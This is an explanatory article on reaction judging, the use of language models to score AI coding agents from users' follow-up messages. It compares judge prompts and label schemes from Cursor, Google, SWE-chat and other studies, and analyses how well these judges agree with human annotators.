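# Using language models to judge AI outputs from users' reactions

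## Judging an AI's work by what the user does next

Reaction judging measures how well an AI system does its work from how its users respond. A language model reads what a user wrote after the system delivered something and labels the delivery a success or a failure. A reaction is anything the user writes or does next, including a follow-up message, an interruption, or silence. Companies apply the method to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as changing a program across several files. They use the labels to compare versions of a product, and some also train models on them.

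Cursor is a coding tool built around such an agent. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build in late 2026 (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026). *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, spring 2026) describes how Cursor tests changes to its harness, the software around the language model that supplies its instructions, its tools and the text it sees. Cursor uses both benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of grading, and A/B tests on live users. An A/B test randomly assigns users or conversations to two versions of a product, so a difference too large for chance must come from the versions themselves. In one Cursor test, described in *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain), both groups of users had the same model, but only one group's agent had a tool that finds code by its meaning.

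An A/B test needs a measure to compare. Speed and cost are easy to record, but Heule and Katz wanted to know whether the agent had done a good job, so they use two other measures. The first, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A low rate is a sign that users had to rewrite the code by hand or ask the agent to fix it. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies to the agent's first output and decides whether the user was satisfied. As rules of thumb, Heule and Katz call a user moving on to the next feature "a strong signal the agent did its job" and a user pasting in a stack trace (the text a program prints when it fails, called an error trace from here on) "a reliable signal that it didn't".

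Cursor publishes no error rates for this judge, so outsiders don't know how often users move on from bad work, or how often the model's label matches the one a human reader would have chosen. This matters for the one decision Cursor reports, which was to shelve a more expensive model for summarising long contexts after it made a negligible difference to agent quality. The decision may well have been right. But a judge that makes many mistakes also makes real differences look smaller, so outsiders can't tell whether the more expensive model had no effect or the judge failed to detect one.

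The differences Cursor reports are small. In the search-tool test, users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when the agent had the tool, and 2.6% more in codebases of 1,000 files or more. Without the tool, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues tested an improved version of Cursor's own coding model in the same way in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Neither team gives sample sizes or margins of error. In both tests, code retention and user replies favoured the same version of the agent, which is somewhat reassuring. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for consistent movement across several measures and avoids optimising any single one.

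### Why companies read reactions

Jain lists several ways public coding benchmarks differ from real use. Many consist of bug fixes or puzzles (one asks for the best move in a chess position), which is not what most developers want from an agent. Many accept only a narrow set of solutions, while a developer's request is usually vague enough to allow several good ones. Tasks from public repositories also end up in training data. According to Jain, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. Cursor built a private benchmark from its own engineers' sessions but still checks it against live traffic, because an agent's output can look correct to a grader but feel worse to the developer using it.

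Another obvious option is to ask users directly. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) mentions that Cursor users can give a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but such explicit ratings are scarce. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) gives the usual reason in the case of search engines, which is that very few people respond because a request for a rating interrupts what they came to do. Reactions take no extra effort from the user, and every conversation ends in one, even if the user just stops replying.

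### From clicks to follow-up messages

Search engines also lacked ratings, long before there were coding agents, and first used clicks as a substitute. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked the eye movements of students using Google and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments. Clicks were informative but biased, because people favoured links near the top of the page even when they had looked at better ones lower down. A click was therefore hard to interpret as a verdict on a single result, but it was reasonably accurate, on average, as evidence of which of two results was more relevant. The main question about judging AI outputs from reactions today is likewise whether a signal too unreliable for one case can still rank two alternatives.

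Researchers also looked at what people typed next. *Query Chains*, a paper on the search engine of Cornell University's library, gives the example of users who search for "special collections" and then for "rare books". Pages that answer the later search probably answer the earlier one too. Hassan (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, proposed a simple rule that a similar query within about five minutes implies the user was dissatisfied with the results of the first. But as *Learning to Personalize for Web Search Sessions* (2020) points out, a reworded search can come either from someone who is struggling or from someone who has found one thing and moved on to another aspect of the same subject.

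Silence is also ambiguous, because a user who does nothing more may have given up or may have found the answer. Search companies had treated a query with no click and no further search as a failure until Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, sampled such queries from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China. A person who searches for the weather in New York, for example, can read the answer on the results page and leave. Li and colleagues judged that between 19% and 55% of the abandoned queries, depending on country and device, were of a kind that a good results page could answer directly. That range is an upper bound on the share of users who left satisfied, since the researchers could not ask them, but even a fraction of it is enough to make a rule that counts silence as failure unreliable.

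People react to voice assistants mostly with words rather than clicks. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019) used three months of logs from Amazon's Alexa to find requests that users had to rephrase, such as "play maj and dragons" followed by "play imagine dragons". They marked each session, meaning a run of requests with gaps of at most 45 seconds, as a success or a failure. An interruption such as "stop" counted as failure, and so did a session that ended when Alexa could not handle the request. They defined success as the absence of failure, so everything else counted as success. Cursor's rule about moving on rests on much the same assumption. But the Alexa team describe a case that goes against it. After the failed request for Imagine Dragons, some customers give up and ask for pop music instead, so they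 move on even though the assistant did not do its job.

A year later, Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, listed signs of dissatisfaction that Alexa's developers could look for, including cancelling, interrupting, leaving a conversation unfinished, rephrasing, angry language, and replies that begin with "no" or "I said". Developers could detect each with a hand-written rule or a specially trained model. By 2024 a general language model could do this from written instructions. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) includes a prompt that describes five patterns of user response for the model to find in a dialogue, among them rephrasing, correction and thanks.

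### From the agent's work to a score

All these methods differ from what people usually mean by "LLM-as-a-judge", which is output judging, where a language model grades the output itself. An output judge for code has to work out whether the code is right. A reaction judge has the advantage that it can leave that to the user, who knows what the task was for and may have run the program. But its label measures the user's satisfaction, and only indirectly the quality of the work. Suppose an agent writes a billing function that rounds some amounts wrongly. A user who tries it on whole dollars doesn't notice the error and asks for the next feature. The reaction judge records a success, which correctly reflects the user's satisfaction, but the function is still wrong. A reaction judge can also record a failure when the agent did what was asked, for example when someone asks for a blue button, gets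 one, dislikes it and complains.

Several steps lie between the agent's work and the figure that a company reads off at the end of an A/B test:

quality of the output → the user's perception of it → what the user writes or does → what the log records → the judge's label → the average over many sessions

Users can misjudge quality because they do not notice a fault. In the second phase of their study, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two Google results for some participants and reversed the order of all the results on the page for others. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the participants had suspected anything.

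Users often let a fault pass without complaint, so what they write may not reflect what they noticed. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, some participants interrupted Alexa or spoke angrily to it after an error, and some replied neutrally or even kindly.

The log can miss what users do outside the product. A developer who gives up on the agent and fixes the code by hand, or asks a colleague for help, stops sending messages just as a satisfied developer does.

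The judge can misinterpret a user's message even when the log is accurate. Hassan describes a person who searches for the height of one celebrity after another. The queries are nearly identical and come in quick succession, so the person may seem to be rewording a failed search, even though the search engine may have answered every query. With coding agents, an error trace can come from a bug that was there before the agent started.

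Finally, an average can change for reasons other than better work. Kohavi (2012) reports an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user, which Microsoft counted as a sign of progress, rose by more than 10%, presumably because people had to search again.

Keep Rate avoids some of these failures because it needs no message and no judge, and it can detect the developer who quietly rewrites the agent's code. But it would still miss the faulty billing function. If nobody notices that code is wrong, it stays in the codebase and draws no complaint, so both of Cursor's measures count it as good. Because both can make the same mistake, their agreement in an A/B test is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

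### Checking the judge

To measure how often a judge is wrong, researchers usually compare its labels with gold labels, which are the labels human annotators settle on for the same conversations. Hassan's study of search is an early example. It used about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries. At least three annotators reviewed each session, including the pages the user saw and the clicks they made, and decided whether the user had been satisfied with the first query in the pair. The majority view became the gold label. Hassan then tested an automatic method that counted a query as successful whenever the next one was not a rewording of it.

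The method labelled 97% of satisfied users as satisfied (its sensitivity) but only 68% of dissatisfied users as dissatisfied (its specificity), wrongly counting the other 32% as successes. Hassan attributes this to some people giving up without rewording their query. Any rule that treats the lack of a complaint as approval is likely to make this kind of error, which makes a product look better than it is. Clicks alone agreed with the annotators on only 39% of queries, compared with 79% for rewording. A model that used both reached 84%, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 86%. All of these figures exclude queries that were not followed by another, about a third of the total in Hassan's logs, where silence was the only reaction.

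Plain agreement can flatter a judge when most users are satisfied. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking away the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human annotator each label 80 of 100 conversations satisfied, and they give the same label to 84 of the 100. If each had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them on average. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. (Hassan's published rates imply a kappa of about 0.6 for the rewording method.) A judge that labelled all 100 conversations satisfied would agree with the annotator 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero, and it would give any two versions of an agent the same score in an A/B test.

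## How a language model turns a follow-up message into a score

What a judge's score means depends on choices people make beforehand, such as which messages to give the judge and which labels it can use. Heule and Katz give two rules of thumb for Cursor's judge but not its prompt, the written instructions the model receives. Other groups have published their prompts. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) used a model to rate the tone of each message that developers at Google sent to an in-house coding assistant, Cider Chat. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used one to label whether the user was resisting what the agent had just done, in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to make their logs public. Tone and resistance often differ, because a user can resist politely or sound angry about something that isn't the agent's fault.

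### Choosing which messages count

The first message of a conversation can't be a reaction, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Nam and colleagues leave it out and treat every later message as a comment on the agent's previous turn. This excludes conversations with only one user message, which made up about a third of their sample. The exclusion can hide an improvement, because if a new version of an agent finishes more tasks at the first attempt and users leave without another message, its best sessions get no score.

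Logs record when a user interrupts an agent, so Baumann and colleagues count interruptions directly and give the judge only the other messages. Cursor limits the judge to replies to the agent's first output. This makes sessions easier to compare, because an agent's later turns depend on what the user wrote earlier, but the judge would miss a failure that begins later in the session.

### Deciding how much the judge reads

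Nam and colleagues give the model only the message. This is cheap, but some complaints are recognizable only in context. For example, "The header is blue" is a complaint if the user had asked for a green one. Baumann and colleagues instead provide the whole conversation up to the message. Each message then needs its own long transcript, so they used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small, cheap model, even though GPT-5.4 had agreed with human annotators more often.

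Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense alongside an instruction in turn 3. To limit its length, they cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving as little as 500 characters per turn in very long sessions, but kept every user message in full.

More context also creates a problem, because a model that can read the agent's work may start to judge that work instead of the user's reaction to it. Tang and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's findings and saw that it sometimes criticised an agent for departing from its own standard of good practice, even though the developer had shown no dissatisfaction.

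The agent's next turn can also provide useful context. Nam and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human annotators, who could read that turn and take an apology in it as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied. An automated judge that followed the same rule might not make allowances, as a person can, for an agent that apologises for everything. If it didn't, a new version of the agent that apologised less would seem to do better work.

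### Separating the user's words from pasted text

Developers often paste errors, code and logs into their messages. Nam and colleagues found that their model frequently mislabeled pasted errors as negative comments, an easy mistake because error messages are full of words like "failed" and "fatal" even when the user has expressed no feeling. To correct this, they added a second prompt for messages the model labels negative. The model classifies the text as an error message, something a person wrote, or a mixture, then extracts the part a person wrote and rates only its tone.

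If the user pasted only an error trace, the extracted text is empty and has no tone, so the message presumably ends up neutral. The extra step applies only to messages that the model first labeled negative, so it can correct messages wrongly labeled as complaints but can't find complaints that the model missed.

Baumann and colleagues leave pasted text in place because their judge has to detect reports that something is broken, and a pasted error is often such a report.

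### Defining the labels

The Google prompt has five labels, from extremely negative to extremely positive. "Negative" means moderately negative language that expresses dissatisfaction, disapproval or discomfort, and the extreme labels are for intense emotion. "Neutral" covers factual text and plain statements of preference. Google staff share the prompt for rating the tone of any text, and it contains no mention of software or agents. By these definitions, "the page is blank after your change" is probably neutral, although it reports a complete failure. A user who writes "I'm so sick of this bug" gets a negative label, even if they are about to thank the agent for finding it.

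Baumann and colleagues define four labels for their pushback prompt:

- A **correction** redirects the agent. The user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes the requirements partway through.
- A **rejection** refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead, as in "undo that".
- A **failure report** tells the agent that its work is broken, as in "I get a 404 now".
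- **Non-pushback** is anything that moves the session forward normally, including a new task, a question or a request that builds on the last result.

The prompt also has rules for doubtful cases. The model should lean towards labelling a message as pushback if it contains words such as "undo", "broken" or "I said", and away from that label if it reads like a separate next step. A model that applies these rules without considering context can mistake "add an undo button" for pushback, even though the user isn't rejecting anything.

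The "correction" label covers both an agent's mistake and a user's change of mind. The prompt gives "actually, let's do X instead" as an example of a correction and "change the button color to blue" as an example of non-pushback. A user who asked for a red button, got one, and now wants blue could write either message. The agent did nothing wrong in either case, but the label would depend on whether the message started with "actually".

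Non-pushback only means that the user didn't object. Baumann and colleagues use a separate prompt to score a whole session from 0 to 100. They tell the model to weigh the session's ending heavily, treating it as positive if the user confirms satisfaction, moves on to a new topic or signs off, and as negative if the user goes silent after an unresolved error. A score of 90 or more means the agent fully resolved every request, and a score below 10 means it produced nothing of value.

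With this second prompt, the model receives the user's reactions along with a summary of the agent's actions and of any code the user saved to the project, and it must also assess whether the code looks correct. One version of an agent could therefore score higher than another because its users were happier or because the model rated its code more favorably.

### Learning the labels from users' ratings

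Nam and colleagues took their label definitions from a prompt already in use at Google, and Baumann and colleagues wrote their own. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, warned that handwritten instructions may not match how people express satisfaction. Their method, developed at Microsoft, started from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. GPT-4 read each conversation with its rating and named up to three ways the user had shown satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The descriptions were too long for a single prompt, so GPT-4 condensed them in batches, carrying the list from each batch into the next. This produced two short lists, called rubrics, one of signs of satisfaction and one of signs of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 then used the rubrics to score unrated conversations.

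*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted these rubrics to label single messages. It used nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise and learning something, and nine of dissatisfaction, including requests for revision, factual errors and the user feeling ignored.

The original method sorts conversations only into satisfied and dissatisfied, so it has no label for a user who shows neither. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared it with other methods on data that had a neutral label, and so had to count every score within a certain distance of zero as neutral. A prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) keeps the two labels but also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1. Without a neutral label or a confidence score, the judge has to guess whether a user who changes the subject was satisfied.

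Learned rubrics can also include items that don't measure the user's reaction. Microsoft's *RUBICON* learned rubrics from conversations about fixing bugs, and one item credits the assistant for providing a code snippet that illustrates the solution. A judge could tick this item after reading only the assistant's answer.

### Asking for a reason before or after the label

A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason can only influence the label if it comes first. Nam and colleagues ask the model to think through its reasons, in at most two lines, before it chooses a label. The pushback prompt of Baumann and colleagues puts the label before the reason. The reason may still help a person reviewing the label, but the model wrote it to fit a choice it had already made. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* has the model list the numbers of the matching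 rubric items, then give the label, and then explain it in a sentence, so the matched items can influence the label but the explanation can't.

Baumann and colleagues instruct the model to analyse the session along five dimensions before scoring it, but their session prompt allows only a score followed by a short reason in the answer. The model can follow both instructions only if it reasons privately before it answers. Baumann and colleagues tried two to four wordings for each task and kept the best, but do not report whether it made a difference if the reason came before or after the label.

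Labels can also vary by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in a language model's choice of words. Baumann and colleagues ran the pushback judge at 0.7, the value suggested for that model, so the same message could get a different label on another run. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation.

### Checking the first answer with a second pass

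Tang and colleagues use a stricter procedure. In the first pass, the model searches a session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer had to correct it. For each episode, the model writes a short description and quotes the supporting messages with their turn numbers. The instructions favour precision over completeness, and the model can return an empty list if it finds no well-supported episodes.

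In the second pass, GPT-5.4 reads only the description and the quotes and decides whether the quotes support the claim. If they don't, it picks one of eight reasons for rejecting the record. Three cover criticism of the agent that the developer never voiced, and a fourth covers quotes that contradict the description. The other four concern facts that the log may not show. The model might have reported in the first pass that an agent never edited a file, when the coding tool leaves file edits out of the chat log. The session might have ended before the agent could finish, or the claim might depend on project details that nobody mentioned. The model might also have mistaken the researchers' own cuts to the transcript for something the agent did.

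The second pass rejected nearly half of the records, but it can't add complaints that the first pass missed. Because the same model does both passes, the second may also repeat some of the first's misreadings. The design is better suited to collecting reliable examples of failure than to counting every dissatisfied user.

### Turning labels into a score for each version

Nam and colleagues convert their five labels into numbers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 and average them over a conversation. Neutral messages count as 0, so they pull the average toward 0. A conversation with one negative and one neutral follow-up averages −0.25, while a conversation with the same negative message and nine neutral ones averages −0.05.

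Shi and colleagues label a conversation satisfied or dissatisfied if at least one message in it is. A conversation can therefore get both labels, and a longer one has more chances to get each. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses the Microsoft rubrics to give each conversation a satisfaction score and a dissatisfaction score, then subtracts the second from the first. The result ranges from −100 to 100, and a zero can mean either that the user showed no feeling or that praise and complaints cancelled out.

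To compare two versions of an agent, a company has to combine the scores from each version's sessions. Suppose one session has nine follow-ups that each score −0.5, and another has a single follow-up that scores 0.5. The average of the two session scores is 0, but pooling all ten follow-ups and averaging their scores gives −0.4. The choice matters because negative conversations were considerably longer than positive ones in Nam and colleagues' data, so pooling gives more weight to the users who struggled longest. Averaging the session scores weights every session equally.

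### One session under several schemes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout page. The agent does so, and the developer replies with an error trace and no comment. The agent fixes the problem, and the developer writes "perfect, now add tests". After the agent adds the tests, the developer writes "actually, drop the codes and take 10% off every order". The agent makes that change, and the developer asks for something unrelated, a dark mode for the staff calendar. The agent adds it and the session ends.

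The table gives the labels that the published definitions suggest, though a real model might not always follow them. It includes the labels for Nam and colleagues' human annotators, who read the surrounding messages and choose between Satisfied, Unsatisfied and Cannot Judge.

| User's message | Nam and colleagues: automatic score | Nam and colleagues: human annotators | Baumann and colleagues: pushback prompt | Heule and Katz: rules of thumb |
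|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error trace, no comment | Neutral, 0 | Unsatisfied if the agent's change clearly caused it, otherwise Cannot Judge | Failure report | Failure |
| "perfect, now add tests" | Positive, 0.5 | Satisfied | Non-pushback | Success |
| "actually, drop the codes and take 10% off every order" | Neutral, 0 | Probably Cannot Judge | Correction | No published rule |
| Request for a dark mode elsewhere | Neutral, 0 | Cannot Judge | Non-pushback | Success |

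No scheme counts "perfect, now add tests" or the dark mode request against the agent, but only the first gets a favourable label from both Nam and colleagues' model and their annotators. Baumann and colleagues count the developer's change of mind as pushback, and it might match the "revision" item in Shi and colleagues' rubric. Tang and colleagues would probably not record it, because the agent had done exactly what the developer asked.

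The session scores differ even more. The Google average is slightly positive, at 0.125. The pushback prompt counts objections in half of the user's follow-ups. The 0–100 prompt would probably give a high score, because the agent eventually met every request and the session ended quietly. A judge that read only the reply to the agent's first output, as Cursor's does, would record a failure because that reply contains the error trace.

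The Google average also counts a lack of evidence as a lack of feeling. Suppose a company instead left out the messages that human annotators couldn't judge. If the annotators couldn't tell what had caused the error, only "perfect, now add tests" would remain, and the session would score 0.5. If they blamed the agent and the company scored that as −0.5, the average would be 0.

### What a pasted error shows

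The most important disagreement is over pasted errors and new requests. Nam and colleagues tell their annotators to choose Cannot Judge when a user pastes a new error without comment or changes the subject entirely. Heule and Katz consider nearly the same two events the most informative.

The Google annotators choose Unsatisfied if the agent's last suggestion directly caused an error, so both groups would count that error against the agent. The groups disagree about what to assume when the cause is unclear.

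Sometimes the follow-up message itself shows whether the agent made a mistake. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent issued a command containing "&&". The developer replied with an error message showing that "&&" wasn't valid in that version of the command line, so the agent was plainly at fault.

In another session, a developer pasted errors from a failed build, and the agent replied that the files named in them didn't exist in the project. The developer ran the build again and pasted the same errors. The first paste gave the agent a problem, and the second showed that the agent hadn't solved it. The two messages look almost identical, so a judge would have to read what came between them to tell them apart. The second paste counts against the agent even if it didn't cause the errors.

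A third case is less clear. A developer asked for more thorough tests, the agent wrote one, and the developer pasted the result, which showed that the program had returned the year 1936 where the test expected 1961. Tang and colleagues' pipeline attributed the failure to a faulty test written by the agent. That may be right, but the developer would have pasted the same kind of message if the test had caught a real bug in the program. The quoted messages don't show which year was correct.

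An error can even be a sign of progress, because fixing one bug may let the program run far enough to reach an existing one. Some agents also ask the user to run the program and paste the output, and a user who does so is only following instructions.

A judge could distinguish many of these cases if its input showed whether the error points to code the agent just changed, whether the same error appeared earlier, and whether the agent asked for the output. The preceding conversation often contains this information, which is a good reason to give the judge more than the message alone. Even then, an error in a file the agent just edited could come from an older fault that the new code exposed.

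### What moving on shows

Moving on to a new request is good evidence of success only if the user has tried the result and found that it works. How the new request relates to the old one can help a judge decide whether that happened. Someone who asks for tests of a new function probably intends to keep the function. A request for a dark mode on a different page is much weaker evidence, because it would make just as much sense if the discount codes didn't work. The Google protocol counts a smooth continuation to the next step as Satisfied, but its example starts with "Perfect", so it's unclear how annotators should treat a continuation without praise.

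Data from another Microsoft product, the web version of Copilot, conflicts with Cursor's rule. Microsoft reports that its rubric method found that users who ran into mistakes there would express frustration or switch topics. Lin and colleagues read follow-up questions as a sign that an answer had made the user curious. The type of product may explain part of the conflict. Someone who gets a poor answer from a web assistant can easily drop the question, while a developer who needs a working checkout page usually has to get it working before going further. Moving on would therefore be a better sign in coding than in general chat. But a developer who trusts the agent, or is in a hurry, may ask for the next feature before trying the last one.

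Waiting until the session ends would help here. If the developer complains about the discount codes ten messages later, a judge that reads the whole session can reinterpret the earlier silence, unlike one that labels each message using only what came before it.

Cursor and the Google annotators also use labels for different purposes. An annotator has to decide what one message shows about one user, and "Cannot Judge" is often the right answer. Cursor wants to know which of two versions of its agent works better. Pasted errors can be useful for that comparison even if many aren't the agent's fault, as long as users paste more of them when the agent does worse work. But the comparison is misleading if the versions give users different reasons to paste errors. For example, if only the new version asks users to run the program and send back the output, its users will paste more errors even if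 its code is just as good. A judge that counts every pasted error as a failure will then score the old version higher.

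## Checks against people who read the same conversations

The human annotators who supply gold labels usually have little or no more information than the judge. Comparing the judge's labels with theirs therefore tests only the step from log to label, which is one of the steps between the agent's work and a company's score. The comparison can show that a judge mistakes "add an undo button" for a rejection, but not that it overlooks a user who was unhappy and wrote nothing, because the annotators would overlook that user too.

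### How often developers object

Baumann and colleagues applied their pushback prompt to a dataset of more than 229,000 user messages. They report the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions. Developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. The pushback rate was similar whether the agent or the developer had written most of the saved code. It varied more with the type of work, reaching 74% for user interfaces and for debugging version-control metadata. Two agents could therefore have very different pushback rates just because their users give them different work, which is a good reason to assign users to agents at random.

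Most of the sessions seem to have gone well, despite a pushback rate of 46%. The model that scored whole sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. Corrections are a normal part of working with an agent, and the pushback label also covers developers who change their minds.

These developers are not typical of all users. They all installed a logging tool from Entire.io, and about 16% of the sessions come from that company's own code repository.

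### Agreement on pushback

Baumann and colleagues compared language models' labels with 100 gold labels that two of the paper's authors had prepared. The two first refined the written rules on 10 messages until they agreed on every label. They then labelled 90 more separately and discussed their disagreements to settle the final labels.

| Comparison | Same label out of four | Same answer on pushback or not |
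|---|---|---|
| The two annotators, 90 messages | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 and the gold labels, 100 messages | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and the gold labels, 100 messages | 67% | 79% |

The annotators' kappa was 0.83 for the four labels and 0.89 for the yes-or-no question. Two people who had worked on the definitions together could therefore apply them consistently, though outsiders with only the written rules might agree less.

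The 46% figure comes from Qwen, the cheaper and less accurate model. The paper reports the models' accuracy rather than kappa, but the annotators' figures imply that about half of the sample was pushback. Chance agreement on the yes-or-no question is then about 50%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.66 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Qwen, both well below the 0.89 between people. The models' values are close to the 0.6 implied by Hassan's results for reworded search queries, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

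For 12 of the 100 messages, Qwen detected the pushback but labelled it as the wrong type. These errors wouldn't matter to a company that only counts objections, but they would matter to one that treats a failure report as worse than a change of mind.

Qwen got the yes-or-no question wrong for the other 21 messages. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it reported objections that weren't there or missed real ones, so the true pushback rate could be lower or higher than 46%.

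The accuracy figures are probably also a little too high. Baumann and colleagues used the same 100 messages to choose the best prompt wording for each model and to measure its accuracy. Some of the chosen wordings may have scored best by luck and would do worse on new messages.

The sample is small too. With 79 correct answers out of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 86%, so the four-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen could be due to chance. The sample is also too small to show whether the judge makes more mistakes with one agent than with another, which a company would need to know before using it in an A/B test.

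### Agreement on whole sessions

People found it harder to agree on the 0–100 score for a whole session. Kappa in its basic form doesn't suit such a scale, because it counts 70 against 72 as just as much of a disagreement as 70 against 10. Baumann and colleagues instead used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between sessions:

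intraclass correlation = variation between sessions / (variation between sessions + variation between annotators + remaining variation)

The intraclass correlation equals 1 if the annotators agree exactly on every session's score, and is near 0 if the scores depend only on the annotator and chance. Suppose one annotator gives three sessions 60, 70 and 80, and another gives the same sessions 80, 90 and 100. They rank the sessions identically, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.33 because the second annotator always scores 20 points higher.

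The two human annotators reached 0.50, so only about half of the variation in their scores came from the sessions. Their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was higher at 0.76. This suggests they agreed better on which sessions went well than on how many points to give. The order matters more for an A/B test because the same judge scores both versions, so a habit of scoring everything high or low cancels out.

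Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model chosen for this task, reached 0.60 against the gold scores, while the two people reached 0.50 against each other. Each gold score was the average of the two people's scores, or a score they settled on together if they differed by more than 20 points. Averaging removes some of each person's error, which made the gold scores easier to match than one person's scores. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model scores sessions better than a person does.

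The people and the model gave fairly close average scores. The people's mean for their 100 sessions was 78.3, and they gave 88 of those sessions at least 50. The model's mean for the full dataset was 73.2, and it gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model and the people agreed on individual sessions, because a judge that gave every session 75 would also come close to the human average.

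### Two kinds of false alarm

Tang and colleagues used their two-pass search on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories to find episodes in which a developer had to correct the agent. Of the sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports coding conversations, and 5,785 from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' dataset.

The first pass found 29,896 episodes, and the second kept 16,118 of them, or 53.9%. In the rest, GPT-5.4 had made two main kinds of mistake. In 42% of the rejected records, it had mostly criticised the agent for something the developer hadn't objected to. The most common case, at 20% of all rejected records, was a claim that the agent had misunderstood the developer's intention when the developer never corrected it. Another 15% faulted the agent for doing something unrequested, and 4% faulted its working style, such as acting without asking first. (The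 42% also includes a few records whose quotes contradicted the description.)

In the other 58%, the model had recorded a fault by the agent that no one could confirm from the log. More than half of these records listed a task as not done, though the agent might have done it outside the chat.

Both kinds of mistake could distort an A/B test. If a new version of an agent takes more initiative and its users like it, a judge that treats unrequested work as a fault would still mark the new version down. If the new version lists its file edits in the chat and the old one doesn't, the judge would more often wrongly report that the old version did nothing, even when both did the same work. Giving the judge a complete record of the agent's actions can reduce the second problem, but it wouldn't stop the judge from applying its own standards instead of the users'.

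The percentages are GPT-5.4's own count of its reasons for rejecting records.

### How well the second pass worked

Two expert annotators reviewed 200 of the records that survived. Every quote appeared word for word in the original session. The judge's precision, the share of records the annotators considered genuine episodes, was 93%, with a plausible range of 89% to 96%. The annotators initially disagreed on only six records.

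Annotators checked whether the judge missed real episodes, which precision doesn't measure. They rated 30 sessions from 0 (the judge missed valid episodes) to 2 (it found them all), and the average was 1.77. That suggests the judge found most of the visible episodes, but the score can't be converted into the share it found. A session with no episodes would presumably score 2 whenever the judge reported nothing.

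Tang and colleagues removed the descriptions of the eight reasons for rejection from the second prompt and kept only the basic instruction to check whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%. Of 30 newly accepted records reviewed by hand, 27 were false alarms. GPT-5.4 recognised these mistakes much more reliably when the prompt described them. A company that writes a judge prompt without first reading a sample of the judge's mistakes may therefore get many more false alarms than the 93% precision suggests.

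Tang and colleagues also repeated the whole process on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. It found 362 valid episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and the types of failure were distributed similarly. The similar totals are reassuring if only the overall rate matters, but the two models could have found different episodes. When both models labelled the causes of the same episodes, they agreed 60% of the time, close to the 65% agreement between two people. But two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

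In another test, they ran the first pass on 30 sessions without cutting long agent turns. Of the episodes found with or without the cuts, 82% appeared in both runs. Differences like these mostly matter for individual sessions. If the differences were random, they would largely average out over thousands of sessions.

### Errors that don't average out

Tang and colleagues argue that isolated mistakes are unlikely to drive their main findings, because those rest on totals and recurring patterns. That is true if the mistakes cancel out, but one of their own results suggests that they don't always.

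GPT-5.4 also labelled how much damage each episode caused. In 90.5% of episodes, it judged that the developer lost only effort or trust. But on a random sample of 100 episodes, its damage label matched the human gold label only 64 times. If it gave the "effort or trust" label to about 90 of those 100, as it did in the full dataset, then at least 26 of the 90 had a different gold label. In that case, the human annotators gave the "effort or trust" label to at most about 74% of the sample.

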